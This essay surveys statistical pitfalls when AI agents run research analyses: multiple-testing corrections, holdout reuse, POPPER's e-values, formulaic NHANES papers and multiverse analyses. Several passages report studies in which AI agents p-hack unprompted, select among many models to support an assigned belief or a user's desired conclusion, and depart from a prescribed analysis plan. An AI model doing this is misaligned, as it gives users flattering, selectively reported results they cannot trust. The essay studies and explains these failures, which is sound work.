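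Benjamini–Hochberg can exceed its limit when the tests are related in certain ways. A variant called Benjamini–Yekutieli stays within the limit however the tests are related. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, which is about 2.9, so only the smallest of the ten p-values would pass. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually a sensible choice for a list of leads that are easy to check. Bonferroni makes more sense when acting on a single false finding would do serious harm.

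### Hidden tests and tests chosen along the way

All these corrections need the true number of tests. If the program had run ten more tests with large p-values and left them out of its report, the thresholds should have been half as high. Only two results would then pass Benjamini–Hochberg and one would pass Bonferroni. The user would see the same ten p-values either way. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers have found that autonomous research systems often p-hack without being told to, varying an analysis until it gives a significant result. Counting the tests in the program's log is safer than relying on its summary.

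Benjamini–Hochberg also needs all the p-values before it can accept any, while an agent tests hypotheses one after another and may have no fixed stopping point. Sargsyan uses a method called LORD, in which each test uses part of an error budget and each finding adds some back. In Sargsyan's example, the first threshold is 0.00027, and a p-value of 0.00009 passes. This raises the next threshold to 0.00247, but the next p-value, 0.048, fails, and the threshold drops to 0.00057.

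In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was 41% with an ordinary fixed threshold and about 1% with LORD, against a target of 5%. A rate so far below the target suggests that LORD misses real effects that a less strict method would find. LORD's guarantee requires the p-values of false hypotheses to be independent of the others, and an agent that designs each test after looking at the same data can easily break this condition.

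Choosing a test after looking at the data makes false findings more likely, even if only one test is run. In Kucharski's first session, the agent noticed a trend across education levels, picked the two most extreme groups, and compared them, which gave a p-value of 0.007. With five equally large groups and no real differences, comparing the highest with the lowest would give a p-value below 0.05 about 29% of the time. Correcting for the one test the agent ran would change nothing, and nobody can say exactly how many tests it would have run if the data had looked different.

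*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) measured a similar effect in 11 language models. Each model analysed 240 experiments in which the treatment did nothing. For each one, it could try ten ways of adjusting the estimate and saw the p-value each time. The false positive rate was 9.6–12.5%, depending on the model, instead of 5%. When the models had to fix each analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. The researchers then reran those same analyses on the complete data and kept the most significant one, and the rate rose to 8.8–12.1%. So fixing the analysis before seeing the data was what kept the rate down. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, probably because ten analyses of one experiment tend to give similar answers.

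### Reusing held-out data

Held-out data solves the problem the first time a program uses it. If the program then uses its score to adjust its next idea, it gradually fits the held-out data too. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to reuse held-out data many times by revealing very little about it.

Their method, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst can use the training data freely, then submit a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout calculates it on both sets. If the two values are close, it only confirms the training value. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. For example, if a model is right 61% of the time on the training data and 59% on the held-out data, the analyst might only get a confirmation. If the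 figures were 70% and 51%, the analyst would learn that the true accuracy is about 50%.

Yes-or-no answers show why this works. Ten of them can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, each of which could lead the analyst to a different next test. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 by 1,024, which gives about 0.00005, covers all of them. If the analyst asks 100 questions and at most two of the answers are "no", there are only 5,051 possible histories, so a threshold of about 0.00001 is enough. Dwork and colleagues use this smaller count in a second method, SparseValidate, which works well as long as most checks succeed.

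A reusable holdout is therefore least suited to a search that mostly produces flukes. The number of checks Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of failures it can tolerate grows only with the square of that size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. These growth rates don't give the number of failures that a held-out set of 1,000 people would allow, which depends on how much error the user will accept.

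The method also fails if the program can access the held-out data some other way. Sargsyan built a component that removes the held-out file from the environment where the language model's code runs, because an instruction not to open the file doesn't prevent the code from opening it. In tests, the code could not read the file even with the exact path. But removing the file doesn't help with a public dataset such as NHANES, which may be in the model's training data or available in a software library.

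### Betting against a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system for testing one hypothesis several times and stopping whenever the evidence is strong enough. They named it POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their ideas. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, the statement that there is no effect:

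1. A language model sees the names and columns of the available tables, but not the values. It proposes something that should be true of the data if there is no effect.
2. Another copy checks whether the proposal really follows from there being no effect, and rejects it if the connection is too weak.
3. An agent writes and runs code to test the proposal, and reports a p-value.
4. The system turns the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
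5. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes everything on each round. In a fair game the average winnings stay at $1, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten. If the chance were higher, the bettor could stop whenever the winnings reached $10 and average more than $1. The e-value remains valid even if the bettor checks the winnings after every round and quits at any point, whereas doing the same with an ordinary p-value would make it invalid.

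POPPER calculates the e-value as

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the winnings unchanged, and anything higher reduces them. Here is one of the system's runs, on the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a signalling molecule of the immune system:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
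|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with differences in immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final product is correct only if the system counted the test without a result as a p-value of 1, which halves the running product. With α at 0.1, the product has to reach 10, so the system accepted the hypothesis after the fourth test. Being able to stop early means requiring stronger evidence from a single test, which would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10. Three tests at 0.05 would reach 11.

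Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's error rate by shuffling the columns of real datasets so that no relationships remained, then counting how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. The target error rate was 10%. They used claims from DiscoveryBench and two sets of claims about genes that regulate the immune molecules interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench, interleukin-2, interferon-gamma | Power on the same three sets |
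|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 8%, 9% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the check in step 2 | 13%, 34%, 30% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31%, 26%, 17% | 74%, 80%, 65% |

Fisher's method isn't valid if the program decides when to stop by looking at the results. POPPER kept its error rate close to the target and detected more than half of the true effects. Nine biologists who tried the interleukin-2 tasks had similar error rates and power but took almost ten times as long.

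These results are from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, false positives rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on interleukin-2. The mathematics guarantees the error rate only if the p-values are valid, and the weaker model often didn't produce valid ones. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* attributes 36% of the failures it analyses to misread p-values. These models are old, but *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents still make subtle errors on well-defined statistical tests.

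The guarantee also requires every test to follow from the hypothesis. ZAP70 is active mainly in certain immune cells, and so are many genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. They would be active in the same tissues even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2, so the second test in the table could count in favour of a false hypothesis. Shuffling the columns removes this relationship along with all the others. The measured error rates therefore include errors from flukes and coding mistakes but not from confounders in real data, so the true rate could be a lot higher.

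Another condition is that the model must not have been trained on the data. Huang and colleagues warn that otherwise it could use what it learned to pick tests that will be significant, which would amount to severe p-hacking. They recommend datasets that are unlikely to have been in the training material, which rules out most of the well-known ones.

POPPER limits the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. If a user ran it on the earlier 500 hypotheses, with 5% true, a power of 60% and α at 0.1, it would accept 15 true hypotheses and up to 47 false ones. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values works even when the tests are related. To report 20 findings out of 500 at a false discovery rate of 5%, each finding would need an e-value of at least 500.

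### What changed in genetics

Geneticists faced this problem long before language models. In a candidate-gene study, researchers picked a gene that seemed relevant to a disease and tested a few of its variants, often at the 0.05 threshold. Different teams picked different genes and published what they found. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) recall an explosion of genomics results that were often biologically implausible or impossible to reproduce. The field responded with much stricter thresholds, pooled analyses, study plans registered in advance and reporting standards.

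Genome-wide studies test millions of variants. With seven million, a threshold of 0.05 would let through about 350,000 by chance, while the usual threshold of 0.00000005 would let through an average of 0.35. *Formal Statistical Replication Analysis in Lung Cancer Genome-Wide Association Studies* uses an even stricter threshold, 0.00000001, and reports that a looser one brought the false discovery rate close to 1 in its simulations. Only effects present in every dataset counted as real, which is a demanding standard. Reaching reasonable statistical power at such strict thresholds requires enormous samples, which geneticists obtained by combining their data.

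The improvement can still disappear when someone collects the published results carelessly. *A resource of “bottom-line” variant associations for 1,281 complex traits* examined 2,602 genome-wide studies. For a given trait, taking every published association gave 12% more true positives than taking only those from the largest study, but 55% more false ones, because the real effects overlap between studies while each study adds its own flukes. A tool that gathers findings from the literature pools published results in much the same way. The resource instead recombines the underlying estimates and accounts for people who took part in more than one study.

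Geneticists all test roughly the same list of variants, so the number of tests is public. This gave them a big advantage over researchers who mine a health survey, who have no such list.

### The flood of papers from one health survey

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The three most common factors were an inflammation index, sleep and vitamin D, so the user from the sleep example is now searching a literature with many such papers.

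Twenty-eight of the 341 papers linked something to depression, and none corrected for the tests in the other 27. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all 28 associations, only 13 remained significant. That result depends heavily on the choice of correction. With Benjamini–Hochberg, all 28 would have remained significant, because every p-value was already below 0.05.

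Neither correction accounts for tests that researchers ran and never published. The latest round of NHANES has over 700 variables. If researchers ran 700 tests and only these 28 were significant, that would be fewer than the 35 expected by chance. But 12 of the 28 had p-values below 0.001, and fewer than one of those would be expected by chance. So some of the associations are almost certainly not flukes, though they may still have an uninteresting explanation.

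Suchak and colleagues also found that researchers often used only part of the data. Only four of 14 papers on the inflammation index used every available year. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. The papers didn't explain their choice of years. There could be good reasons for it, but picking years is also an easy way to get a significant result.

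A follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), found 411 papers that repeated the same 156 pairs of factor and condition. The yearly number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease but, as with the myeloma studies, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

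Repetition can also hide a correction. Three of the papers reported that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more thorough analysis of NHANES found the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total on Google Scholar, while the thorough one had two. A tool that ranks sources by citations, or counts how many papers agree, would get this question wrong.

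The problem extends beyond one survey. Spick and colleagues compared publication numbers for 36 health datasets with forecasts from earlier trends. Nine datasets stood out, including NHANES and UK Biobank, with a total of 23,005 papers in 2025. That was 11,577 more than forecast and three times as many as in 2022. The timing and the increasingly similar titles suggest that AI was involved, but Spick and colleagues couldn't tell how any particular paper was written. Nor can a forecast identify which papers are the excess ones, and some of those may be good.

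The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) advises reviewers to watch for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, and the lack of a preregistered plan or of a correction for multiple tests. Ide and Nakayama's *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. PLOS describes its own policy more mildly, as a set of common standards for the research question and the age of the data.

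Researchers can search NHANES honestly. In *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*, Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2026) tested 619 exposures, such as nutrients and pollutants, against 305 body measurements and published every result. They ran 123,774 tests, of which about 6,200 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. With a Bonferroni correction, 5,674 passed, and at a false discovery rate of 5%, 15,386 did.

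Of the associations that passed Bonferroni, 41% were also significant at the 0.05 level in more than one round of the survey, compared with 0.8% of those that passed neither correction. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because the combined data that made the associations significant included the same rounds. On the other hand, a single round is much smaller than the whole survey, so a real effect may not reach significance in it.

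The typical exposure that passed the strict Bonferroni correction explained only 0.6% of the variation in the measurement. Some associations were also hard to interpret, because 932 significant ones reversed direction after Patel and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and income. For example, people with more cadmium in their blood had a higher body mass index before the adjustment and a lower one after it.

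### Whether large databases must contain meaningless correlations

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue more generally that any sufficiently large database must contain meaningless correlations. They were replying to Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves".

Some patterns are mathematically unavoidable. A string of eight 0s and 1s can avoid having three equal digits at equal distances, as 01100110 does, but a string of nine can't. For example, 011001100 has a 0 in the first, fifth and ninth places. Similarly, any group of six people includes either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. However long a pattern of this kind is, a large enough database must contain it, even if the data came from a random number generator.

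The theorems are correct, but they don't show that a careful search would report such patterns as discoveries. A random string of a million digits typically contains about 35 equal digits at equal distances. The chance of this happening at any particular set of 35 equally spaced places is about one in 17 billion, but there are about 15 billion such sets, so the pattern would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

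Calude and Longo go further and conclude that most correlations are spurious. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they prove that nearly all long strings of digits are random, meaning that no program can compress them much. But their proof is about all possible databases, and the ones scientists use aren't a random sample of those. A table of planetary distances and periods, for example, is easy to compress because Kepler's law lets us calculate one column from the other. We therefore can't use the proof to determine what share of the correlations in NHANES are meaningless.

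They also write that more data means more meaningless correlations, which is true of extra columns. Kucharski's 11 variables make only 55 pairs, but about 12,000 of the sleep study's 234,000 pairs would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Extra rows don't increase the number of pairs that pass by chance, and they make chance correlations smaller. The correlation between two unrelated variables is typically around 0.1 in size with 100 people and around 0.01 with 10,000. A user who ignores tiny correlations is therefore much less likely to be misled by chance in a long table than in a short one, although extra rows don't correct for confounders or a biased sample.

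## Choosing an analysis and seeing how much the choice matters

Correcting for the number of tests helps when a program has tried many hypotheses. But one hypothesis and one dataset can also give different results, because someone has to decide how to measure each variable, whom to exclude, what to adjust for and which statistical method to use. One complete set of these choices is called an analysis path.

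Suppose a tool tests whether coffee drinkers have more trouble sleeping, using an invented survey of 1,000 coffee drinkers and 1,000 other people.

| Group | Told a doctor about trouble sleeping: coffee drinkers | Told a doctor: others | Sleep under six hours: coffee drinkers | Sleep under six hours: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers, all under 50 | 100 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
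| Other people under 50 | 60 of 300 | 120 of 600 | 75 of 300 | 120 of 600 |
| People aged 50 or over | 190 of 500 | 120 of 300 | 150 of 500 | 78 of 300 |

The simplest path is to compare everyone on the first outcome. Of the coffee drinkers, 35% have told a doctor about trouble sleeping, compared with 29% of the others, and the p-value is about 0.004. But shift work can both disturb sleep and make people drink coffee, so an analyst might leave out the shift workers. Older people in this survey drink more coffee and sleep worse, so the analyst might also compare people within each age group and average the two differences, weighted by group size. Coffee drinkers then report trouble to a doctor about one percentage point less often, with a p-value of about 0.7. Finally, the analyst might instead count people who sleep under six hours, since many bad sleepers never tell a doctor. Coffee drinkers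 are now 4.5 percentage points more likely to sleep that little, with a p-value of 0.04.

Each choice is easy to defend, and a report would normally include only one of these results. Three choices with two options each give eight possible analyses, and ten such choices give 1,024.

### When people analyse the same data

Researchers first measured the effect of such choices with human teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In a later study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

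It is hard to say afterwards what caused the differences. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that the factors identified in the immigration study explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results, and about 95% remained unexplained. Human teams usually hand in a final analysis without a record of everything they tried and dropped.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

AI agents can keep that record. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) ran Claude Code on four disputed questions: how immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria is related to body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one. All 40 had the same data and the same instruction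 to analyse it rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing its earlier results, and then picked one of the 100 as its main finding.

The immigration data came from the 73-team study, so Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with people. They classed 42 of the human teams as pro- or anti-immigration based on beliefs the teams had stated beforehand. Each team had estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration teams' estimates were 2.8 points higher on average. The gap among the agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also reached different results on the other three questions.

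Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between the two groups of agents shrank to 0.8 points but was still far larger than chance would explain, so the agents were finding support for their beliefs even where no real link existed.

The agents differed even more in statistical significance. The gap in average z-scores (the number of standard errors between an estimate and zero) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. An agent that can choose from 100 models can probably find one with both a convenient estimate and a small margin of error.

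Most of the reports looked sound. After another agent repaired faulty calculations of uncertainty, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level statistical training judged each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as the methods in a typical paper and had no access to the other 99 models.

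I wouldn't put much weight on a pass from this kind of review. The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 70% of the 40 reports, but two reviewers passing reports at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another too. Still, the study gives good reason to think that a reader who sees only the final report will usually miss this bias.

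### Exploration and selection

A belief can affect which models an agent tries (what Miao and colleagues call exploration) or which results it reports (selection). Both effects appear in the logs. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same average results on all four questions. The averages moved apart over the next nine rounds, and the gap widened again when each agent picked its main finding.

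In one case, two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and found that support for welfare was slightly lower where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent raised the possibility that other differences between countries may have produced the result, and looked only at changes within each country. That objection is reasonable, but an agent whose view the first result supported had no reason to raise it.

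Miao and colleagues mapped the possible results by adding 20 agents with no stated belief and pooling every model the 60 agents had tried. Of more than 6,000 models, 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Models that used the stock (the share of residents born abroad) had about a ninth of the odds of a positive result, after adjustment for the other choices. Models that used the flow (net migration) had about five times the odds. Pro-immigration agents used the flow more often.

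A country can have many foreign-born residents and few new arrivals, so the two measures capture different things. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "immigration" means in the hypothesis. That can't explain all of it, because a gap remained when Miao and colleagues told every agent to use the stock of foreign-born residents and a single combined measure of support.

### The m-value

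Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the results that other paths would have given. They call it the m-value, short for "multiverse value":

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis path drawn at random from a pool of acceptable ones. Unlike a p-value, which is based on how the result of a fixed analysis would vary with new data, an m-value is based on how the result would vary if the same data were analyzed differently.

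They estimate it in four steps:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, and one with no stated belief.
2. Several agents work from each description and log every model they fit.
3. A reviewer removes the models with major errors.
4. A program finds the share of the remaining results that are at least as low as the reported one and the share that are at least as high, and doubles the smaller share.

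For example, one human team reported a strongly negative effect, with a z-score of −12.2. The result's m-value was 0.03, which means about 1.5% of the 4,392 models, or 66 of them, gave a z-score at least that low.

The whole pool cost about $100. The middle 95% of its estimates spanned 4.0 percentage points, while the average 95% confidence interval from a single model was 1.4 points wide. A reader of one paper on this question would see only the smaller uncertainty.

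If the human teams' analyses were like random draws from the pool, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the 897 did. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. However, about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of method that the agents never tried, and some of these could give unusual results for that reason alone. The human results ranked in much the same order against a second pool, built with Codex and GPT-5.4, but both kinds of agent may overlook the same kinds of analysis.

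A low m-value is a useful reason to ask why an analysis differs from the others, but it doesn't mean that the result is wrong. If most analysts forget to adjust for an important confounder, the one who remembers may get an unusual answer.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Differences between agents' results need not come from different beliefs. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) describes 480 attempts to have six models analyse records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The estimated slope could differ in size and even in sign between runs with the same prompt and settings, including at temperature zero. The main causes were small decisions in preparing the data, such as how to sort the records and what to do with missing values. Most of the slopes were not significantly different from zero, though, so the conclusions varied less than the estimates.

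Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on a large American stock fund and asked how the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose over the period. The choice of measure also depended on the model. Of 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, so a researcher's choice of software could have decided whether volume appeared to rise or fall.

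The evidence on stated beliefs is mixed. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, one of them the soccer data. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues and found almost no effect on the estimates. The designs differed in several ways:

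| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5 |
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration, and none stated |
| How often the prompt raised the belief | At the start and again in each of ten rounds | At the start |
| Procedure | Revise the models after each round of results | Write a plan, then carry it out |
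| Estimate compared | The one model each agent picked | The average of all the models in a run |

Any of these could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time. I suspect the reminders and the chance to revise after seeing results made the biggest difference. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the prompts also told the agents to "approach empirical analysis from this perspective". The choice of model seems a less likely explanation, because they found a similar gap with Codex and GPT-5.4.

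A stated goal has a clearer effect. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models on hospital prices simulated so that mergers raised them in three of six departments. Some prompts said "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices", and others said that the user wanted to show that they did or did not. The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tended to lower their estimates most when the user wanted to show no effect. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, because a model that finds no effect to begin with can't lower its estimate. But wanting to "show" something is close to an instruction, and many users would phrase a request that way.

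Direct instructions to look for support had the largest effects. Bertran and colleagues told some agents to expect no support for the hypothesis and explicitly encouraged others to p-hack. The share concluding that the data supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Asher and colleagues tested the same two kinds of prompt in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026). According to Miao and colleagues' summary, explicit prompting could make the agents inflate their estimates, while a hint about the desired direction had only a modest effect.

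Alizadeh and colleagues also asked agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, although the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from three to five. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias enters when the agent interprets its estimates. The verdicts fit that conclusion, but the measure averages everything an agent tried, so it could easily miss an agent running the usual models and then picking a convenient one.

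The plans show how the verdicts changed. Some of Claude Code's plans had a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the new instruction, 12 of 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. Without it, nine plans had no rule, and only two of those runs ended in support.

### Mistakes that are not defensible choices

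Some analyses are simply wrong. Miao, Zou and other colleagues built P-Bench to test for this, and describe it in *Fisher-R1*. Its 425 tasks come from economics, biology and medicine. In each, an agent gets a question, a dataset and a description of the data. It must choose a statistical test, run it, report the p-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. The 222 hard tasks need more careful methods or contain deliberate flaws in the data.

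In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of the sample that is cancer cells. A few extreme values make the two seem strongly related. GPT-5.4 flagged these outliers but still ran an ordinary linear regression and reported a significant association. The association was not significant in a rank-based test, which uses the order of the values but not their size. A user who saw the warning about outliers in the log might have assumed that the agent had dealt with them.

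The table gives average percentage scores for one attempt. A "close" p-value is within 0.5 of the correct one after conversion to a z-score. For example, if the correct p-value is 0.04, anything from about 0.011 to just under 0.05 counts as close.

| Model | Right decision, easy tasks | Right decision, hard tasks | Right decision and close p-value, easy | Right decision and close p-value, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
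| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 58.3 | 64.7 | 30.5 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 33.0 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 63.4 | 65.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 51.5 | 41.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 76.9 | 59.8 | 45.0 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 46.8 | 54.2 | 26.3 |
| DataMind-14B | 69.0 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 37.5 | 36.3 | 13.2 |
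| DataMind-7B | 60.3 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.1 | 37.4 | 26.3 | 18.2 |

Random guessing would get half the decisions right, so 58% on the hard tasks is poor. Scores can fall below 50% partly because answers that the scoring program can't parse count as wrong.

The two Fisher-R1 models started as the Qwen-2.5-Coder models in the table. Their developers trained them on simulated datasets, where a program can calculate the correct p-value, and rewarded answers close to it. The training helped a lot, and a small model roughly matched GPT-5.4. But when the developers examined one attempt by the 7B model at each task, it met the stricter standard on only 23% of the tasks with deliberately flawed data, compared with 57% of the others.

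Some of the "errors" may be defensible choices, because each task has one reference answer and *Fisher-R1* acknowledges that several procedures can be reasonable for the same task. The true error rate is therefore probably somewhat lower than the stricter scores suggest, though ignoring the outliers is still a mistake. But P-Bench is too easy in one respect. Every task has a single hypothesis, so an agent could get a perfect score without ever correcting for multiple tests.

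### A plan fixed in advance

The usual remedy for a flexible analysis is to plan the steps before seeing any results. In the earlier experiment with treatments that did nothing, this brought the false positive rate much closer to 5%. The plan should include the rule for reaching a verdict, because many of Claude Code's plans left it out.

A plan doesn't remove a bias its author already had. An analyst who expects immigration to increase support for welfare could choose the flow measure in advance and then follow the plan perfectly.

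Agents also don't always follow a plan. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) reports a test in which Claude analysed records of treatment for an eye disease. The plan included an instruction, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the main model. Claude still included it in every run that split the patients' records into time intervals. In several of those runs, an estimate that should have been about 1.43 came out between 1.22 and 1.26. When Claude wrote its own plans, two of the best ones led to some of the worst analyses. The code is therefore worth checking against the plan line by line, especially the exclusions.

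The deterministic statistical machine described in *Repost* (Leek, 2014) is a stricter version of the same idea. The user uploads a dataset and asks a question, such as whether two variables are related. The machine always uses the same method for that kind of question and runs a fixed set of checks for problems such as outliers, confounders and missing data. It publishes the report immediately, so anyone who kept altering the data to get a better result would leave a "multiple testing paper trail".

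This would stop an agent from trying 100 models and picking one, but the machine may be locked into the wrong method. If it always used linear regression, everyone who repeated the analysis would find the same false association in the tumour data and appear to confirm it. GPT-5.4 had detected the outliers too, so the machine's check for them would help only if it then switched to a better method. The user would still choose the dataset and the variables, and could test different choices in another program first. I think the public record is the better half of Leek's proposal, because it would be just as useful with a flexible agent.

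### Reporting every path

The opposite approach is to run every reasonable analysis and publish all the results. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published papers. One agent lists the analytic choices, and a second rejects the invalid ones before any results exist. A third runs combinations of the rest, and a fourth checks the code. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, which cost $28 to $96 per paper.

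The system reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers. It then ran 1,755 alternative analyses and counted how many gave a statistically significant effect in the published direction. The share ranged from zero to 78% across the papers. In five papers, the authors had claimed that a result was robust in some way, but their own data didn't support the claim.

Most of the findings could still be true despite those low shares. The effects usually kept the same direction but were often no longer significant, in some cases because the system calculated the uncertainty more strictly than the authors had. A real effect in a small study could also lose significance this way.

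The share of paths that agree also doesn't measure how likely a result is to be true. In the coffee example, coffee drinkers sleep worse in seven of the eight paths. But if shift work and age both distort the comparison, only the two paths that account for both are worth considering, and those two disagree. The next step would be to find out which outcome is the better measure of bad sleep, which running more paths wouldn't show.

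A list of choices can also be incomplete. Balaji and colleagues recommend extracting the choices from the code of finished analyses, because some never appear in the written report. They note that Bertran and colleagues classified their agents' choices with a list drawn up in advance, and about a third of the 1,120 items recovered didn't fit it.

### Several independent agents

Cui and Alexander recommend running the same analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the full range of results. This is cheap and quickly shows whether an answer depends on a choice the user never noticed. If the user of the stock-market data had run both Claude and Codex, the difference between dollars and shares would probably have come up.

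Agreement is less informative, because agents tend to make the same choices. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the stock data. None tried a method based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. In the eye-disease study, six separate runs made the same mistake with a cutoff and got 5,794 cases instead of 5,978, so a user who compared those runs would have taken the wrong number as confirmed.

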